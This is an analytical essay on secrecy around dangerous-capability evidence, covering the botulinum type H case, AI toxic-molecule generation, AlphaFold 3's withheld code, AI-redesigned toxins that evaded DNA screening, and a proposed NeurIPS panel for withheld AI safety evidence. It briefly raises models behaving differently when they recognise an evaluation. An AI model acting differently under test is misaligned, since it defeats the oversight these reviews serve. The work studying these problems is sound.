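The journal's editors said they had expected the authors to share the strain and data with reputable scientists, but they published the paper without making sure of this and had little leverage afterwards. In Arnon's defence, the danger would have been real if the claim had been right. Leonard Smith, an army scientist who had wanted the strain for years, called the decision a judgement call and declined to say that Arnon was wrong. The California department said it had moved carefully because the discovery was unusual for it and posed no immediate threat.

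For about six months, readers who could not check the science also had a false reason to trust the secrecy. An editorial in the journal stated that a committee from several branches of the US government had reviewed the manuscripts and approved them for submission. The federal health department corrected this in May 2014 in a letter to the journal, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014). Korch wrote that officials had talked to Arnon about the work but had never received the manuscripts, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department had already admitted in April that it had wrongly told the media that federal agencies were behind the decision.

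Once the CDC had the strain, it took less than a year to test the toxin. On 18 December 2014 NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice, and that studies with nerve cells supported this result. The toxin was a natural hybrid. One part acted like type F, but the part that antibodies mainly recognise was very similar to type A, so antitoxin against type A worked. By then the alarming claim had stood in public for 14 months. The CDC and Wisconsin scientists published their study six months later.

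Much of the delay came before publication. If Arnon had handed over the strain right after the May 2012 meeting and the CDC had worked at the same pace, the CDC would have had its answer by about the end of April 2013, before Barash and Arnon submitted their paper on 17 May.

Even the correction depended at first on private evidence. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence on 11 December 2014, apparently before anyone had publicly reported that an antitoxin worked. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory team, explained to CIDRAP that the FDA scientists knew this from the CDC. This was a sensible use of secret results, but for a week most readers could not have known why the sequence was now safe to release.

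It's still unclear why the Californian tests failed. Maslanka guessed that the army's antitoxin, an older product, may have been weaker than the one the CDC used. That doesn't explain why the antitoxins the CDC supplied failed too.

The original alarm did have some basis. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019) report that type H takes far more antitoxin to neutralise than ordinary type A does, and that one vial might not be enough for some patients. By contrast, Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* calls type H a false alarm, and NPR wrote that the stockpiled antitoxin would neutralise it "just fine". Barash and Arnon both co-wrote the 2019 paper and had a reason to rescue part of their claim, but they now accept that type A antitoxin neutralises the toxin, and other laboratories with the strain can repeat the measurements.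 Both the 2013 alarm and the 2014 reassurance were too simple, and scientists could correct the second only because they no longer had to rely on one laboratory.

### How far this applies to AI models

Hiding the bird flu methods would have made misuse somewhat harder and hindered surveillance to some extent, but the main finding would still have been believable. In the botulinum case, secrecy shielded a mistake about whether existing defences worked. AI companies make the same kind of claim as the botulinum paper when they suggest that a model's attacks would get past current defences. A demonstration against an undefended network can't establish that. Defenders are often best placed to test it, but they need access to the model or its attacks.

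In a commentary that CIDRAP reported in 2015, Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, judged that the journal had been right to publish the warning and redact the sequence. But he thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and been given the sequence in confidence. A third party with no stake in the research could have held the data, or the researchers could have agreed to a date for releasing it. Either arrangement would suit an AI company that withholds test questions or transcripts. Anthropic's deadlines for publishing software flaws already work like Keim's release date, whereas withholding data "until countermeasures exist" sets no deadline.

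Sharing should be easier with AI in one respect. When California sent bacteria to another laboratory, that laboratory could grow more of them. An AI company can let outsiders run a model remotely, record what they do and cut off their access, without giving them a copy. The risk of misuse is therefore a weaker excuse for keeping qualified testers out. But those testers depend on the company's continued permission, whereas after January 2014 the CDC no longer needed Arnon's consent to repeat its tests.

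The comparison is weakest on timing. The bacteria the CDC received in 2014 were the same strain California had described, so a late check could settle the original claim. AI models change quickly. Outsiders were arguing about two versions of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement, and Anthropic had a successor within months. A correction that took 14 months, as it did for type H, would probably concern a model that few people still used, and the company would have made several new claims by then.

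An AI test may also be less decisive. The CDC could give mice the toxin with and without antitoxin and see which survived. No test of whether a model helps novices make a weapon is both as direct and as safe, and even the Active Site trial's results were consistent with a wide range of effects. Outside testers with full access to the model could still be as divided over such a claim as the NSABB was over Fouchier's paper.

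## AI papers published with hazardous material held back

In 2012 the plan to share the bird flu methods with selected scientists failed, partly because nobody had a system for choosing the recipients. Journals have since faced similar decisions about AI research. In 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a paper about a drug-discovery program that had proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules, but without the molecules themselves. In 2024 *Nature* published AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, without its code. In 2025 *Science* published a study of whether AI-redesigned toxins get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The journal let a non-profit decide who may see the sensitive data.

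| Paper | What reviewers saw | What readers got | Who could check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | Details of the method | A summary and graphs | Teams able to build a similar program, but only for the computer search |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | No code, according to one reviewer | A description and a web server | Users of the server, within its limits, until the code came out six months later |
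| Redesigned toxins, 2025 | Unclear; *Science* rejected a first version as too vague | The paper, with sensitive data and code on application | The screening companies that took part, and approved applicants |

### The 40,000 molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses AI to search for new drugs. In 2021 it spoke at a conference on chemical and biological weapons that Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, helps run. To prepare, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, tried misusing their own software. The program normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic, and they changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range they had set. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Many were new, and the program predicted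 that some of these would be more toxic than VX.

Because the program resembles open-source software, a skilled team could test the claim about the search by building its own version and seeing whether it also generates dangerous molecules. But the team would then have its own list of possible weapons. The paper's best evidence is that the program generated VX and other known agents, since chemists already know these are lethal. The paper says the training data did not include them, which would rule out simple recall, but readers can't confirm this without knowing exactly which data the company used.

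The claim about the new molecules is much weaker. Software estimated their toxicity from data on other chemicals. Such estimates are least reliable for molecules unlike those chemicals, and a search that keeps the highest scores will tend to favour molecules whose toxicity the software overestimates. The paper also doesn't establish that anyone could make the molecules. The program had learned mostly from molecules that chemists can make, which improves the odds but doesn't prove that any particular structure can be made.

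Critics concentrated on this gap. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*). She thought new regulation might be premature without better evidence. Margaret Kosal added, in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (*EMBO Reports*, 2024), that making and handling a toxic chemical is difficult even when chemists know it well, and harder when nobody has studied its properties. Marc-Michael Blum replied to the original paper in the journal that had published it, with "No chemical killer AI (yet)". *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) cites Blum's reply for the point that attackers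 would find the older agents easier to use than new ones. Cédric Invernizzi, one of Brackmann's co-authors, had also co-written the original paper.

Urbina and Ekins could not have answered these critics safely. They chose not to narrow down the list or make any of the molecules, and the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that they were right to stop there. Publishing the list would not have settled the matter either, because structures alone don't show which molecules work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review, concludes more narrowly that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program but left the toxicity of the molecules unknown.

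The reviewers had access to more information than readers did, since the paper says that details of the method "were available during the review process". In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides that reprints most of the paper, Ekins adds that Spiez Laboratory approved the manuscript before submission and that the editor and reviewers then cut details the authors had been willing to print. The journal named two reviewers, one who designs drugs by computer and one who works on the ethics of AI, so together they could judge the method and the case for publishing it. There is no sign that either reran the program. Ekins says the journal then released the paper by accident, before telling the authors.

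### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fold and how they bind to DNA, RNA and drugs. Researchers had built a great deal on AlphaFold 2 because its code was open. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. Readers got a description of the method, with an outline of the algorithms, and access to a web server that ran predictions. The server limited the number of predictions per day and offered only a short list of small molecules. Outsiders could therefore check some predictions about proteins, but they could not test one of the paper's most important claims, that the model worked on new drug candidates.

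Within an hour, structural biologists were complaining by email. Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, summed up their view of the paper's claims as "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them," according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. Wankowicz and others sent *Nature* a letter of protest on 14 May, as Retraction Watch reported in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), and more than 1,000 scientists eventually signed it. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter and had reviewed the paper, said he had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. A computer scientist pointed out in Undark that June that the journal's own policy required authors to make code "promptly available".

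DeepMind's explanation was that the server struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting its business interests, according to a *Nature* news story that Human Progress excerpted in *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using the model to develop drugs.

*Nature*'s editors defended the decision in an editorial, *AlphaFold3 - why did Nature publish it without its code?* (2024). They argued that companies do much of the world's research and that journals should find ways to review and publish it. The editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, also seemed to tell reporters that biosecurity and ethics were reasons to publish without open code. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* objects that DeepMind had never explicitly given those reasons.

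DeepMind's next actions fit the commercial explanation better. Soon after the protest began, it promised to release the code within six months, which would be odd if it considered the code dangerous. It released the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use only, a restriction that mainly protects a company from its competitors. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, went only to academics who asked for them. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users to expect approval in two or three days. Checking for a university address may keep out some people with bad intentions, but if the restriction were meant for biosecurity, DeepMind would also ask applicants what they plan to do with the model.

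By November, Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery had already built similar models from the published description. These replications support the main scientific claim, but they took months of work that a download would have saved, and few university laboratories would have had the resources to do the same.

The editors' argument for getting companies to publish is reasonable, and readers can weigh it against the loss of reproducibility. Their vague mention of biosecurity is harder to weigh, because readers can't tell whether anyone assessed the danger. It also makes people more likely to dismiss the next paper that withholds something for a good reason. A journal could avoid this by printing the authors' reason for each missing item and saying whether a specialist in that risk agreed.

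### A non-profit as gatekeeper

Companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare ordered sequences with those of known toxins and pathogens, but these checks are voluntary in the United States. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. Nearly all the redesigned sequences passed the screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). At a workshop that October, an official who led biosecurity work at the US National Security Council advised the pair not to circulate their paper.

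The researchers treated the problem like an unpatched software flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by Horvitz, they worked in confidence with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months and delayed public disclosure until the companies had widely adopted the fixes. The repaired software caught almost all of the sequences the researchers considered potentially hazardous.

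The study makes three claims, which deserve different amounts of trust. The first is that the old screening missed redesigned toxins. Several of the people who wrote the paper work for companies and institutes that build screening software or sell DNA, and they had little reason to invent a failure in their own products. The second is that the repairs work. The same companies benefit from this claim, so independent checks matter more here, and a checker would need the withheld sequences or equivalent ones. The third is that the redesigned proteins would still be toxic, which the study doesn't test, since nobody made the proteins. If most of them do nothing, the old gap in screening was less dangerous than it looked.

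At a workshop, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, one of the authors, said it is very hard to know when a real threat exists because researchers can't make such proteins to see whether they are "excellent weapons" (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). Another participant suggested that government facilities could do the riskiest experiments under strict controls. Those experiments could show whether a threat is real, but outsiders would have to trust another secret result.

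The same uncertainty made it hard to decide what to publish. Diggans said that the experts who reviewed an earlier report on the project for hazards disagreed widely, mostly because some tolerated more risk than others. The most cautious had the most influence, because the authors kept removing material until every reviewer was satisfied. The Tech reported that *Science* then rejected the first version of the paper submitted to it because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study.

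The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want access give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Microsoft describes several tiers of material in order of hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

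Microsoft's team also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. IBBIS can declassify material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. These provisions address several of the problems that made the bird flu plan fail. They also go further than the journal did in the botulinum case, where it left the sharing to the authors.

IBBIS, which controls access, is not fully independent of the study. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS as a contributor, so IBBIS may decide whether to give access to critics of its own employee's work. A committee of outsiders could largely remove this concern if IBBIS published the members' names and the reasons for refusing people. The confidentiality agreement matters just as much. It should let approved scientists say publicly if they find that the repaired software misses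 many sequences, even while the sequences stay secret. Otherwise, they could replicate the study but not share their most useful results.

Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised a more basic objection at the National Academies workshop. He said a developer loses control of a product once anybody gets access to it, and some tools can't be divided into tiers. A developer can use a signed agreement to penalize a leak, but not to undo it. The objection is weaker for a model that people can only use remotely. Carter proposed a broader system of managed access in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026).

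Microsoft says that, to its knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access before as a way to manage an information hazard. Its account gives no figures for applications or approvals, and no outside replication through the scheme seems to have appeared in the 14 months since publication. *Science* has shown that a journal can accept the arrangement, but it is too early to know whether outsiders can use it to correct a mistake. The repairs will also need new tests. One expert told the Science Media Centre that existing software screens for known dangerous proteins, and that a major challenge will be to predict which newly designed ones are dangerous.

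### What journals require now

In February 2026, Springer Nature, which owns *Nature* and *Nature Machine Intelligence*, had a short general policy called *Dual Use Research of Concern*. It covers research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, safety or security. The benefits of publishing such research must outweigh the risks, and editors can consult experts or order a separate peer review of the risk. Where regulations apply, authors should disclose whether their study counts as dual-use research of concern and name the authority that approved it. The publisher can also correct, retract or remove a paper later, though that does little once people have copied it.

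The policy does not mention AI, model weights or restricted access, and it doesn't require authors to show reviewers the material they withhold from readers. An editor can insist on this, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* had the details available in 2022, two years before Dunbrack reviewed AlphaFold 3 without the code. But if a peer-reviewed paper has missing data, readers can't infer that the reviewers saw the data.

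Other publishers rely on committees and case-by-case decisions:

- The American Society for Microbiology set up a committee after the bird flu dispute to give papers of concern an extra review. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the 2025 workshop that the society had asked authors for changes but had not yet rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity.
- *Science* accepted tiered access for the Wittmann paper in October 2025. Valda Vinson, one of its editors, said at the workshop that journals are the last step in the process and that others should assess risks and set up access controls before submission.
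- bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review, passes worrying submissions up to more thorough checks. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said that it needs more resources and a process for knowing what to worry about.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues wrote in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (May 2026) that journals and bioRxiv had not meaningfully updated their dual-use policies since the rise of generative AI. They argue that official oversight rules centre on listed pathogens and agents, whereas an AI model can produce a harmful design that isn't on any list. This criticism doesn't quite fit Springer Nature's policy, which is worded broadly enough to include such a design. Its weakness is that it leaves nearly everything to the editor's judgement.

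Sharma and colleagues also tried to measure how much sensitive material reaches bioRxiv. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 for keywords, which left 2,361. GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these and flagged 232. If it flagged the other keyword matches at the same rate, about 1% of all the papers would be flagged. This estimate is shaky because human experts did not check the results on a large scale, and a second AI model's scores averaged about a sixth as high. Abstracts also rarely contain details that would help someone carry out an attack. The study is therefore stronger evidence that automated screening is cheap than that bioRxiv is publishing many dangerous papers.

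It does suggest a practical improvement. Journals could leave abstracts open and restrict hazardous methods to researchers whose identity they have confirmed, as some genetic databases already do. This would make the *Science* arrangement routine. But authors can avoid a strict journal by submitting to a more lenient one, and Imperiale told the workshop that publication is "way too late" to stop dangerous work. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison noted that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about journals and post their models and results on their own websites. AI companies publish their system cards this way too, so no journal editor can require them to show reviewers the evidence.

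## A proposal to make AI conferences check withheld safety evidence

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers accept or reject papers much as they do at journals. A conference could therefore require someone to examine the withheld evidence for a dangerous-capability claim before it publishes the claim. In May 2026, Varad Vishwarupe and three colleagues at Oxford proposed that NeurIPS do this. Most of the rules then in force allowed authors to withhold evidence if they gave a reason.

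### What conferences required in 2026

ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS are the leading machine-learning conferences. The ACL venues cover language technology and share a review system, ACL Rolling Review. USENIX Security is a leading conference on computer security. In the table, "desk rejection" means rejection without a full review.

| Venue and edition | What it asks of authors | If they withhold data or code |
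|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track, 2026 | A checklist, and some way to reproduce the results | Acceptable with a reason |
| NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets track, 2026 | Public datasets, and public code for benchmarks and tools | Restricted access only in exceptional cases |
| ICML 2026 | Code encouraged | Counts in the decision |
| ICLR 2027 | A reproducibility statement recommended | No stated penalty |
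| ACL Rolling Review, checklist updated for October 2024 | A checklist | Acceptable with a reason; desk rejection for systematically giving none |
| USENIX Security 2027 | An "Open Science" appendix | Authors must explain, and show reviewers the material if possible |

NeurIPS tells authors in its checklist that answering no to a question is "perfectly acceptable" if they justify the answer. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the paper. NeurIPS is firmer about reproducibility in general. Authors who test a closed model may limit access to it, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". Its example is access for registered users, which suits a commercial chatbot better than a set of pathogen questions.

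Ethics review doesn't fill this gap. According to the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, whose members can comment on it but not reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. The code of ethics mostly concerns harm that research might cause, and its reading list includes the 2022 paper on toxic molecules. Authors can submit code in confidence, but reviewers don't have to look at supplementary material.

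A paper about a new test would probably go to the Evaluations & Datasets track, where secrecy is harder. NeurIPS requires authors there to make datasets and code public by the deadline for final versions. Its FAQ, updated on 7 April 2026, allows a private set of test items only if the public part is the main contribution (NeurIPS, 2026). It also permits restricted access as an "exceptional measure" for the public good, such as for medical data, but the application procedure must be open to a large section of the public. A test whose questions could help someone make a weapon could hardly meet that condition.

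USENIX Security has gone furthest toward checking withheld evidence. Its 2026 call for artifacts (the code, data and other materials behind a paper) required reviewers to judge the authors' reason for withholding anything. Authors might, for example, withhold material because it included zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. If the reviewers rejected the reason, the authors had to share the material or the conference wouldn't publish the paper. Authors could also submit withheld material to a separate committee, which could run it in confidence and award a "Results Reproduced" badge. This step was optional, and USENIX relied on instructing committee members to keep the files confidential and not retain them.

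In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX lists "licensing restrictions, adversarial risk, or harm to study subjects" as reasons not to publish an artifact, but it still wants reviewers to see the artifact if at all possible. So a large conference already runs a form of confidential checking, though it designed the process for software, not biological weapons.

### Which papers the proposal covers

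Vishwarupe and colleagues would apply their rules to papers that make a "frontier AI safety claim", meaning a claim about the safety of a highly capable general-purpose model. The term covers only claims that governments, standards bodies or buyers are likely to use. A test score counts only if the authors use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, has adequate safeguards or is fit for release.

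A model counts as highly capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, or 10^26, the figure in a Californian law. (The higher figure is redundant, since any model above it also exceeds the lower one.) A paper about a smaller model is covered if it reports any test of whether the model can help with weapons, hack autonomously, replicate itself or deceive strategically, whatever the result. Authors therefore can't avoid the rules by training a small but dangerous model, or by reporting such a test without drawing a conclusion from it.

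Authors of such a paper would submit a claim inventory, which lists each safety claim, the materials someone would need to evaluate it, the level of disclosure the authors want and the main uncertainties. Each claim also needs a scope statement covering four things:

- which version of the model the authors tested, for instance an early checkpoint, the launch version or a version with its refusals weakened
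- whether they tested it offline or in real use
- which other components were present, such as tools, monitoring or human oversight
- what could make the result misleading, such as scoring errors or a model that recognises it is being tested

A scope statement would have prevented some of the confusion over the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The proposal would also require a measure of uncertainty for every numerical safety claim. In its checklist, NeurIPS already asks authors to say whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Anthropic did not say this when it reported its bioweapons planning trial. Like the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests, the inventory mostly calls for facts that would not help an attacker.

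### Three tiers and a limit on what secret evidence can support

The authors would assign each claim to one of three tiers, and reviewers could challenge their choice:

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Test prompts, code, scoring rules, data or stand-ins for it, the model version and instructions for a rerun | Any conclusion the evidence justifies |
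| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | The materials, to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary and the reasons for redactions, to the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons nobody can review the evidence | Background only |

The central rule covers the restricted tier, which is evidence that no outsider may check, even in confidence. Authors may still mention a claim based on this evidence, but they can't use it to conclude that a model is "below threshold" or safe to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this right-scaling the claim. A paper whose main contribution depends on restricted evidence would not be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper.

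This rule is sensible for a company that refuses to show anyone its tests, but it is harder to apply when a government holds the evidence. The US agency that tests Anthropic's models on nuclear weapons gives the company only summary figures, so Anthropic could not give the evidence to a conference panel. The agency might count as an approved auditor, but it would then be vouching for its own tests. If it didn't count, NeurIPS would have to treat results from some of the best-qualified testers as background.

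Under the plan, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist in the first year, and ordinary reviewers would check that the answers were present and coherent. A pilot of the confidential panel would follow in the second year. In the third, accepted papers would carry one of three labels: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". Authors who gave a weak reason for secrecy would have to revise it, and those who claimed the controlled tier in bad faith would face desk rejection.

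The labels follow a scheme from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which puts badges on computer-science papers. Separate badges show that the materials are available, that reviewers have examined them, and that someone other than the authors has obtained the main results. Authors can show reviewers proprietary material without publishing it. The proposed label "Confidentially Reviewed" corresponds to ACM's badge for examined materials. None of the three proposed labels corresponds to the badge for validated results, so a reader could not tell from the label whether anyone had repeated the test.

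### The example with 2,400 hidden prompts

To show how the controlled tier would work, Vishwarupe and colleagues invented a paper about a model called Frontier-7B. According to its title, a kind of refusal training reduces the model's uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons below a critical threshold. If "7B" means seven billion parameters, the model would need about 240 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^25 operations, so the paper would be covered because of what it tests rather than how much compute trained the model.

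The inventory has three claims. The main one, in the controlled tier, is that the model stays below a "medium uplift" threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The public claim is that training raised the refusal rate on a published set of prompts from 71% to 94%. (This is described as a reduction in the example, presumably by mistake.) The restricted claim is that 90 days of monitoring suggested that incidents did not escalate. The authors may report this claim only as context.

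For the main claim, the panel receives:

- all 2,400 prompts and where they came from
- the instructions and rubrics for the AI model that scored the answers
- the threshold and the reasons for it
- the score on every prompt, with figures on how well scorers agreed
- a hash of the model version, instructions for gaining access to it and logs of its internal activity on some prompts

The panel then publishes a short statement that the claim is "adequately supported within the stated scope", with three caveats. On a sample of 200 prompts, the AI scorer disagreed with the majority of human scorers about 8% of the time, and the authors did not allow for this when they compared the result with the threshold. They tested the model without tools or the ability to work in steps, so the claim does not cover its use as an agent. They also did not test whether the model behaved differently because it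 recognised the evaluation.

The public summary calls these gaps minor, but readers couldn't judge that. If the 8% rate holds for the whole set, the scorer marked about 190 answers differently from how people would have. That hardly matters if the model was far below the threshold, but it could reverse the conclusion if the model was close. The summary gives neither the score nor the threshold as a number. The missing tools matter at least as much, because the claim is that the model lacks a capability.

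The invented panel also misses a larger problem. The test has no control group, so it can't measure uplift. The title also credits refusal training with the result, although the version tested had its refusals weakened. Readers can find both errors of reasoning without seeing any secret prompts. A real panel might have caught them too, and a brief example can't cover everything. But confidential review should not replace open criticism of the paper's argument, and a "Confidentially Reviewed" label might discourage that criticism.

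### Who would sit on the panel

The panel would have five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms. Staff of national AI safety institutes could join, as could academics who had taken no money from a leading AI company for 24 months. One appendix also admits people from evaluation organisations such as METR, provided no single developer supplies most of the organisation's funding, but the main text leaves them out. Industry researchers could advise but not vote.

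Members would have to withdraw from a case if they had written a paper with one of the authors in the previous five years, had a funding relationship with the submitting organisation in the previous two years, owned a significant stake in it, or had an immediate relative working there. The five-year co-authorship limit is stricter than the three years in NeurIPS's handbook and the two years at USENIX.

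NeurIPS reviewers normally don't know who wrote a paper. To preserve this, a host institution would receive the secret material and remove the authors' names. Members would then read it in the host's secure environment, under a non-disclosure agreement, with their access logged and no copies allowed. The conference's senior chairs would choose a host with expertise in the subject, which could be a national institute, an evaluator or a university laboratory.

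Blinding conflicts with recusal, because panel members can't withdraw over a tie to the authors if they don't know who the authors are. The host or the chairs would have to compare names and identify the ties for them. Blinding may not work anyway, since few companies have a frontier model and members might recognise one from its answers. It would be simpler to tell the panel whose model it was and publish the members' conflicts of interest.

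The pilot would take at most five papers per cycle and require 200 to 300 panel-hours in total. That is 40 to 60 hours per paper, or roughly six to 12 for each panel member. One person reading the 2,400 prompts in the example at one a minute would need 40 hours, before looking at any answers. Members would therefore have to sample the material, and they should report in the published statement how much of it they read.

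### Would companies publish elsewhere?

Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to object that they don't need NeurIPS. They reply that companies submit their most significant technical work there because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate reports lack, and that regulators recognise the difference. As evidence, they cite three influential training methods that they say appeared "at or around" NeurIPS. But in their reference list, they cite one of the three, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, only as a preprint.

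Companies also have less reason to seek peer review for a capability claim than for a new method. Anthropic itself published its claims about Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4, so NeurIPS could not have applied its rules to them. Review is also slow. For the 2026 conference, authors submitted full papers by 6 May and received decisions on 24 September, 20 weeks later. A company may have a newer model by then, as Anthropic did within months of announcing Mythos Preview.

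The proposal also includes the reply that readers learn something about a claim if the company making it can't meet even the controlled tier. This is true of a paper with a "Restricted Claim" label, but if a company never submits a paper, readers learn nothing, because they can't tell whether the claim would have failed review or the company just didn't bother to submit it.

The burden might therefore fall mostly on academics, who do need conference papers. The rule covers any paper that reports a test of autonomous hacking, so a university team testing a commercial model would have to fill in the inventory, even though it might not know exactly which version the company was serving. The rule would affect companies more if regulators gave extra weight to labelled papers, or if companies agreed to submit the claims in their system cards to the same panels.

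### Are there enough independent experts?

Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies whose work they would check. The five-year rule on co-authors would shrink it further, especially since papers often have a dozen or more authors. Five papers a cycle is probably manageable. If more arrived, the senior chairs would send some to a single panel member and others to a host's own reviewers, keeping the full panel for the claims that could affect policy most.

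Several hosts would be less vulnerable than one to a budget cut or a change of government, but they might apply different standards. To check for this, the NeurIPS panel would compare a sample of the hosts' statements under the plan, though that won't reveal much when there are only five papers. The appendices are also inconsistent about whether the NeurIPS panel or the host writes the statement.

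The recusal rules cover only people, but institutions can also have conflicts of interest. The UK's AI Security Institute, a likely host, depends on companies to let it test their models without safeguards. It might also have produced some of the evidence in a paper it was hosting. Authors could ask for another host if they could show a conflict of interest or a history of hostility. Readers and critics would need a similar right, because they have more to lose than the authors do from a host that is too friendly to a company.

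### Can a panel vouch for a test it doesn't run?

Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not produce new evidence" and say it is meant to complement audits, shared benchmarks and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The panel would judge whether the evidence it received supports the claim.

Careful readers can find many problems, such as wrongly marked answers or the apparently unreachable threshold in Anthropic's planning trial. But they can't tell from a company's records whether it left out its most alarming runs, or whether the model would have done better with more effort. Johnson's doubts about the botulinum paper likewise remained unsettled until the CDC had the bacteria.

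The panel would have instructions for gaining access to the model, so it could go further with modest extra effort. Suppose the host drew 60 of the 2,400 prompts at random, ran them again and scored the answers itself. If all 60 results agreed with the company's records, the host could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of all the records would disagree. It would have to allow for the model's answers varying between runs. This reproduction would use the company's own prompts, so it would catch careless or invented records but not a badly designed test. To look for missed capabilities, the host would need time to try its own prompts and tools.

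USENIX's committee already runs withheld material when authors ask it to. NeurIPS could do the same and reserve a separate label for results that someone outside the company has reproduced. "Confidentially Reviewed" would then mean only that experts had read the evidence.

### Alarming and reassuring claims

Most of the proposal's examples are reassuring claims, such as that a model gives no uplift above a threshold or that its safeguards work. But the rules as written apply equally to alarming claims. They cover any paper that tests for a dangerous capability, whatever it finds, and a restricted claim can't support the conclusion that a model has crossed a threshold either.

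The botulinum case is a good argument for requiring evidence for alarming claims as well as reassuring ones, since secrecy kept others from correcting an alarming claim. Companies can also benefit from alarming claims, because a model that is too dangerous to release sounds impressive. If only reassuring claims needed evidence, companies could exaggerate their warnings freely.

But the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. If a panel wrongly accepts a claim that a model is safe, people may use a dangerous model without protection. If a company discovers a serious danger but can't show anyone the proof, readers may still want to take precautions. The rules would let the company publish the warning as background, but reviewers would reject a paper whose main finding was the warning. A better rule would follow Anthropic's approach to Opus 4, where it took a precaution without claiming that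 the model was dangerous. NeurIPS could let restricted evidence support a recommendation for more testing or temporary safeguards, but not a firm claim that a model is safe or dangerous.

### Whether anyone has adopted it

By early December 2026, no conference appeared to have adopted the proposal or publicly rejected it. The authors wrote it for NeurIPS's Position Paper Track, which publishes arguments about how the field should work. NeurIPS (2026) said in March that it wanted a broader range of papers in that track. The 2026 submission rules were already in place when the proposal appeared. ICLR's rules for 2027 and USENIX Security's preliminary ones, both online by July, contain no claim inventory or tiers. ICLR now requires authors to state how they used AI, but its reproducibility statement remains optional.

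Even if NeurIPS accepted the paper, it would not have to follow the advice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that machine-learning conferences should set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, a prominent place for papers that challenge earlier research. They included a sample submission criticising a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025. NeurIPS published *Position* that year and selected it for a talk too, but what the conference offers in 2026 is narrower than the proposed track. Its Evaluations & Datasets track welcomes attempts to reproduce or audit earlier evaluations, and it has a reproducibility track for papers that the journal TMLR has already accepted. USENIX Security has moved the other way and will take no replication submissions in 2027.

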